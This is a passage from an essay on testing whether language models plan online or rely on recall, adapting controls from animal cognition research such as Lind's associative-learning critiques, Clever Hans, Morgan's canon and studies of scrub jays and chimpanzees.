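Some sceptics would disregard a language model's success for as long as recall could explain it. Their best argument is that researchers should hold language models to the same standard as animals. Lind weakened the studies of apes and ravens just by showing that associative learning could explain the animals' choices. A language model has far more to draw on than an animal that has exchanged a bottle cap 35 times. It need not even have seen the test question in training, since approximate retrieval could piece together an answer from similar questions.

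Models also sometimes give a memorized answer that the prompt rules out. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is due to operate on his injured son says, "This boy is my son." The riddle doesn't state the surgeon's sex, and the expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, report that models gave the same answer to altered versions in which the mother had died in the crash.

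The comparison with Lind is weaker than it looks because he specified a learning rule and tested it in a simulation. A sceptic who says only that a model may have interpolated has not specified which texts it used, how it combined them, or on which tasks this would fail. Because this explanation fits any result, it can't predict when the model will succeed or fail. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point about the claim that a model is only predicting the next token. That claim is equally compatible with superficial pattern matching and with a general ability.

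Once sceptics specify a mechanism, researchers can test it. Retrieval that depends on familiar words should fail when the words change. GPT-4 did fail this way, but Corrêa and colleagues found only a small drop in performance for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini could still be retrieving answers by recognising familiar structure, which needs a different test. The sceptics have a strong case when a model passes a published spoon test, because the published answer is a specific and likely source, but a weaker one when nobody can name a source that would have supplied the answer.

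Grzankowski and colleagues compare the surgeon riddle with the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. But Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less prone than models to the mistake about the surgeon. Even if the comparison excuses the models' mistake, it is not evidence that they can plan.

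### Rebuilding the controls

Other researchers think the logic of the animal tests still works if the controls change. The experimenter lists the ways a subject could succeed without the ability being tested, then creates conditions in which those ways fail. This logic does not depend on rewards. In *Position*, Sunayana Rane and colleagues draw five principles from animal research, and the table shows how they apply to planning tests.

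| Principle | What it could mean for a planning test |
|---|---|
| Design controls as an opponent would | Find the easiest way to pass without planning, and add items on which it leads to the wrong choice |
| Vary the materials | Change how the objects work as well as what they are called |
| Study the failures | Record which wrong object or step the model chose |
| Keep behaviour and mechanism apart | Report what the model solved, and claim that it planned only with evidence of how it did so |
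| Meet the subject where it is | Use a format the model can read, and check that it has understood the story |

Melanie Mitchell argues for similar principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been responding to slight, unintentional changes in people's expressions.

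A test usually needs more than one control. *Position* describes an experiment by Brannon and Terrace on whether macaques can recognise the number of elements in a picture. A monkey could succeed by comparing the total dark area instead, so they kept the area constant. But then pictures with more elements had smaller elements, so the monkey could use element size. Brannon and Terrace eventually used seven sets of pictures, each designed to block a way of succeeding without recognising number.

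Language models can also reach a correct answer by an unintended method. Mitchell's group asked people and models to solve visual puzzles and state the rule behind each solution. When the solution was right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. A planning test could similarly include a question about what would have happened if Mira had taken the vennet.

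Badly chosen controls can also hide an ability. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe a test of whether dogs can track hidden objects. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the reward in the new place, and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did poorly, apparently because they were following the container, but other tests suggest that they can track hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues see the same problem in arithmetic tests for language models. The way long numbers are split into tokens can cause errors, and splitting them differently greatly improves the results.

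It is harder to list the alternative explanations for a language model's success than for a horse's or a monkey's. Hans lost his cue when he could not see a face, and Brannon and Terrace's monkeys could respond only to what was in the pictures. A language model's training text shapes its weights, and researchers can't remove that influence for a single trial. The closest equivalent to a blindfold is to test a model trained only on old text, but such models are also much less capable.

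This way of working is also slow. Mitchell recounts a dispute that began in 2007, when researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another team noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only after being helped, and found that the infants' choices followed the bouncing. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 with new experiments. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. By comparison, OpenAI released o3 about seven months after o1-preview. A dispute of that length would outlast many models, and the published exchange could enter the training data of later ones.

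These difficulties limit what the tests can show, but the tests are still useful. Animal researchers never had a complete list of alternative explanations for a pass either, and ruling out the most likely one is still progress. Developers can also publish a model's weights, which lets anyone keep testing the same model for decades. The conclusion drawn from a pass should name the explanations that the controls ruled out, because the pass is not evidence against the others.

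### How different must a new task be?

Grzankowski and colleagues ask how much a new task has to differ from what the model has read. They target one kind of argument that language models lack an ability. The critic assumes that a model with the ability should succeed on every kind of task for which that ability is enough. If the model fails on one such task, the critic concludes that the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere, and becomes less confident that the model has it. A tutor might similarly suspect that a student has memorised her questions if he does well on her tests but only guesses on other teachers' tests.

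A critic who wants to show that a model has memorised can seldom search the training data, and so has to write new tasks. If a new task only changes the names in a familiar one, success might reasonably be attributed to contamination, so the critic may need a task that differs more. How much more it must differ is a "murky theoretical question", according to Grzankowski and colleagues, and critics who rely on such tests should ideally be able to answer it. Their answer must also allow for human performance, which depends heavily on prior experience and on how a task is worded.

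The question can seem to lead to a regress, although the paper does not say so. Suppose a model takes the sorl to Mira's gate. A critic objects that the story has the same structure as the spoon test. The researcher writes a task with a different structure, and the critic replies that stories often contain obstacles and tools for removing them. Every new task will resemble something familiar, because nobody could understand it otherwise. If any resemblance is enough to explain success, no test could count as evidence of planning, even in a child.

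The regress stops if the critic has to explain how the resemblance leads to the right answer. A model that has read about spoon tests may know that it should take whatever the earlier problem requires, but it still has to find out what the gate requires and which object provides it. Whether the model is planning online depends on how much of the answer the closest text supplies and how the model fills in the rest. It is planning online if it does so by working out what each object would lead to.

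A researcher could check this as Lind did, by writing a simple program for each suspected stored rule and running it on every item. If one of these programs solves an item, a model's success on that item is poor evidence of planning, however unusual the wording. Success on an item that none of them solves is better evidence, though only against the rules that somebody thought of. Some cases, such as the traveller's adapter, would still be borderline, but not all.

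Grzankowski and colleagues put the question of novelty to critics because they think it reasonable to ascribe undemanding mental states, such as beliefs, to a system that appears to have them, unless someone gives a good reason not to. Animal researchers, by contrast, usually do not credit a subject with planning until they have ruled out simpler learning. Anyone who offers a model's success as evidence of planning assumes that the task was new enough, so they need to answer the question as much as critics do.

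### Animals and human participants are not naive either

A strict naivety requirement would also exclude many animals, such as birds that natural selection has prepared to store food. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which scrub jays learned that one room reliably provided breakfast and another did not. While learning this, they had only powdered food, which they could not store. One evening the experimenters unexpectedly gave them food they could store. The eight birds stored an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

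Nobody had rewarded the jays for storing food in either room, so practice in the experiment cannot explain the difference, but an inherited tendency to store food where it has been lacking might. Scrub jays also seem to know what they have stored, where and when, but Suddendorf and Busby, in *Mental time travel in animals?*, do not find this convincing evidence of mental time travel.

An animal's upbringing and earlier experiments also prepare it for a test. Webster and Rutz (2020), in *How STRANGE are your study animals?*, propose that researchers report seven features that could make their subjects unusual, whose initials spell STRANGE: social background, trappability, rearing history, acclimation, natural changes in responsiveness, genetic make-up and experience. In their examples, close contact with human culture affected how well chimpanzees used tools, and chimpanzees that had learned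 one solution to a task were slower to learn others. Similarly, in the unpuzzles, a remembered solution got in the way of an easier one. Webster and Rutz add that long-lived laboratory animals can build up complicated experimental histories, which they think researchers should document better.

Prior learning is also hard to rule out in wild animals. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, discuss a 275-day study of five wild chimpanzees. The chimpanzees set off earlier for breakfast trees whose fruit attracted more competition, and tended to sleep on the way to trees with figs, which were available for a shorter time. The researchers counted only the first visit to each tree, to exclude learning during the study, but the chimpanzees were adults, and nobody knew what they had learned before it began. Thom and Clayton suggest what amounts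 to a changed-rule variant, in which researchers briefly detain a chimpanzee in the morning to see whether it changes course for a tree that competitors are less likely to have emptied.

Human participants may have done the same experiment before. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues had people complete the same 12 tasks twice, between a few days and a month apart. They measured each task's effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, the average d fell 23%, from 0.82 to 0.63. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person from the higher-scoring group would outscore one from the other group about 72% of the time when d is 0.82 and 67% of the time when it is 0.63.

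The reduction was greatest for people who switched to a different condition the second time. Chandler and colleagues do not know the cause, but suggest it could be practice, further thought about the task or a wish to perform in a certain way. Earlier participation can affect results even if people do not remember it, so asking them whether they have seen a task before is not a reliable check. The study measured differences between conditions, which became smaller. It does not show that exposure makes people better at a task, which is the concern with planning tests. Experiments whose purpose is harder to guess may also be less sensitive to repetition.

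Animals, like pretrained language models, come to a test already prepared. Natural selection and upbringing shape what an animal notices and tries, and researchers would not exclude a crow because its ancestors handled twigs. They describe its history as well as they can and look for tasks it could not solve from that history alone. The same approach is reasonable for the general know-how a language model gains from pretraining.

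The comparison fails for descriptions of the test itself. A model's training text may include an account of the two-room experiment, including the correct choice and the reasons psychologists disagree about it, while scrub jays inherit no such account. A bird's inherited preparation is also limited to the problems its ancestors faced, so researchers can test it on something else, but a model's training text may cover any problem they choose. The human participants are a closer match because people can read about experiments, but no one has read more than a tiny part of the text used to train a model.

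Language models are easier to study in other respects. Developers can select the training text, so they can train two models that differ only in whether that text describes the spoon test. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of those descriptions. Experimenters cannot do the same for a jay's inherited dispositions, because they cannot raise a jay without its evolutionary history. Training such a pair of models as capable as the current ones would be very expensive, but the comparison could be made on a smaller scale.

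### A general procedure learned from text

A model could learn a general procedure from text and apply it to a new problem. This is a third possibility besides the two that sceptics and their opponents often contrast, remembering the answer and working it out. Ruis and colleagues found signs of it in arithmetic, where documents that explained a method influenced many answers. Whether applying a learned procedure counts as planning depends on what the procedure does. The table shows three things a model might have learned and how it could use each in the longer version of Mira's story, where the whistle sets off a bell and the bell opens the gate.

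| Learned from text | Use in Mira's story | Online planning? |
|---|---|---|
| An answer: "take the sorl" | It repeats the answer | No |
| A rule about stories: an early obstacle matters later | It returns to the passage about the gate and picks an object that shares words with it | No |
| A way of searching: start from the goal and ask what would bring it about, step by step | The gate needs the bell, the bell needs a whistle, and the sorl whistles in the pool | Yes |

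A model that uses the search procedure has to consider what the available actions would lead to in this story. If the notice changes, the same procedure leads to a different object. Using the procedure therefore meets the definition of online planning, even though the model did not invent the procedure. People also learn ways of planning from others. A child taught to think backwards from a goal is still planning when she does so.

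Grzankowski and colleagues support this view by arguing that predicting the next token covers many tasks, since completing a sum requires arithmetic and completing a syllogism can require logic. A model may fail to learn reasoning from such examples, but the training objective does not imply that it must fail. How a model was trained therefore does not rule out that it can reason, since it may have learned to reason through that training.

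Recall and online planning are competing explanations of a particular answer. Someone who learned to multiply at school may still answer "56" to 7 × 8 from memory. Similarly, a model that has learned a search procedure may not have used it on a given problem. The novelty requirement is meant to settle whether it did, and does not require the procedure itself to be new.

Many learned procedures are more general than the rule about stories but less general than the search. Examples include the Blocksworld routine of putting every block on the table and rebuilding the towers, and whatever Belcamino and colleagues' small model learned, which worked only in the domains it was trained on. A researcher can test how general a procedure is by changing what an action does. A fixed routine will then produce the old plan or an impossible one, whereas a search should find a new plan if one exists and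 the model has interpreted the change correctly.

Some psychologists would not call even a successful search mental time travel, because a model could search without imagining a future event as something it would experience. Thom and Clayton argue that future-thinking has several components rather than being a single ability, and that no two species are likely to have exactly the same set, so a pass-or-fail test will be of limited use. A language model could likewise be good at searching through actions but have no equivalent of remembering its own past.

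### Morgan's canon and "functional" planning

Animal researchers often justify their caution with Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. *Position* explains that, under this rule, researchers should not attribute behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. A researcher applying the canon would explain the behaviour of Lind's apes and ravens by associative learning rather than planning. Rane and colleagues recommend similar caution with language models, partly because people can easily attribute human thinking to a system that writes fluently.

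Morgan's canon is difficult to apply to a language model because nobody has a scale for ranking its abilities. Remembering millions of passages would be extraordinary for a bird but may be easy for a large network. If the test is public, recall is probably the simpler explanation. If a program has just generated a thousand new problems, a model cannot have stored all the answers, and one general procedure may be a simpler explanation than a thousand close adaptations of remembered answers. Grzankowski and colleagues add that simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are equally good in other respects, such as how well they predict what the subject will do next. The canon is therefore a reason to test for recall first, but not to assume it.

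Researchers can also describe the behaviour without choosing an explanation. Adult meerkats give young pups prey they have already injured, and do so less as the pups age. This looks like teaching, but most definitions of teaching require the teacher to represent what the pupil knows, and nobody has shown whether meerkats do. Biologists therefore call it "functional" teaching. *Position* suggests also using "functional" for language models that pass theory-of-mind tests when there is no evidence of how they do it.

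By analogy, "functional planning" would mean that a model reliably produces courses of action that solve problems, however it does so. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans for hundreds of new tasks from public domains would justify the term for tasks of that kind. Researchers can use the term to report a useful ability before the dispute about recall is settled, although readers may soon drop the word "functional".

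Calling a model's planning "functional" does not remove the need for new tasks. A model that has passed only published spoon tests has shown functional planning on those tests, and perhaps nowhere else. Researchers still have to test it on unfamiliar problems, such as a delivery schedule with a rule nobody has used before, to learn how it would handle them.
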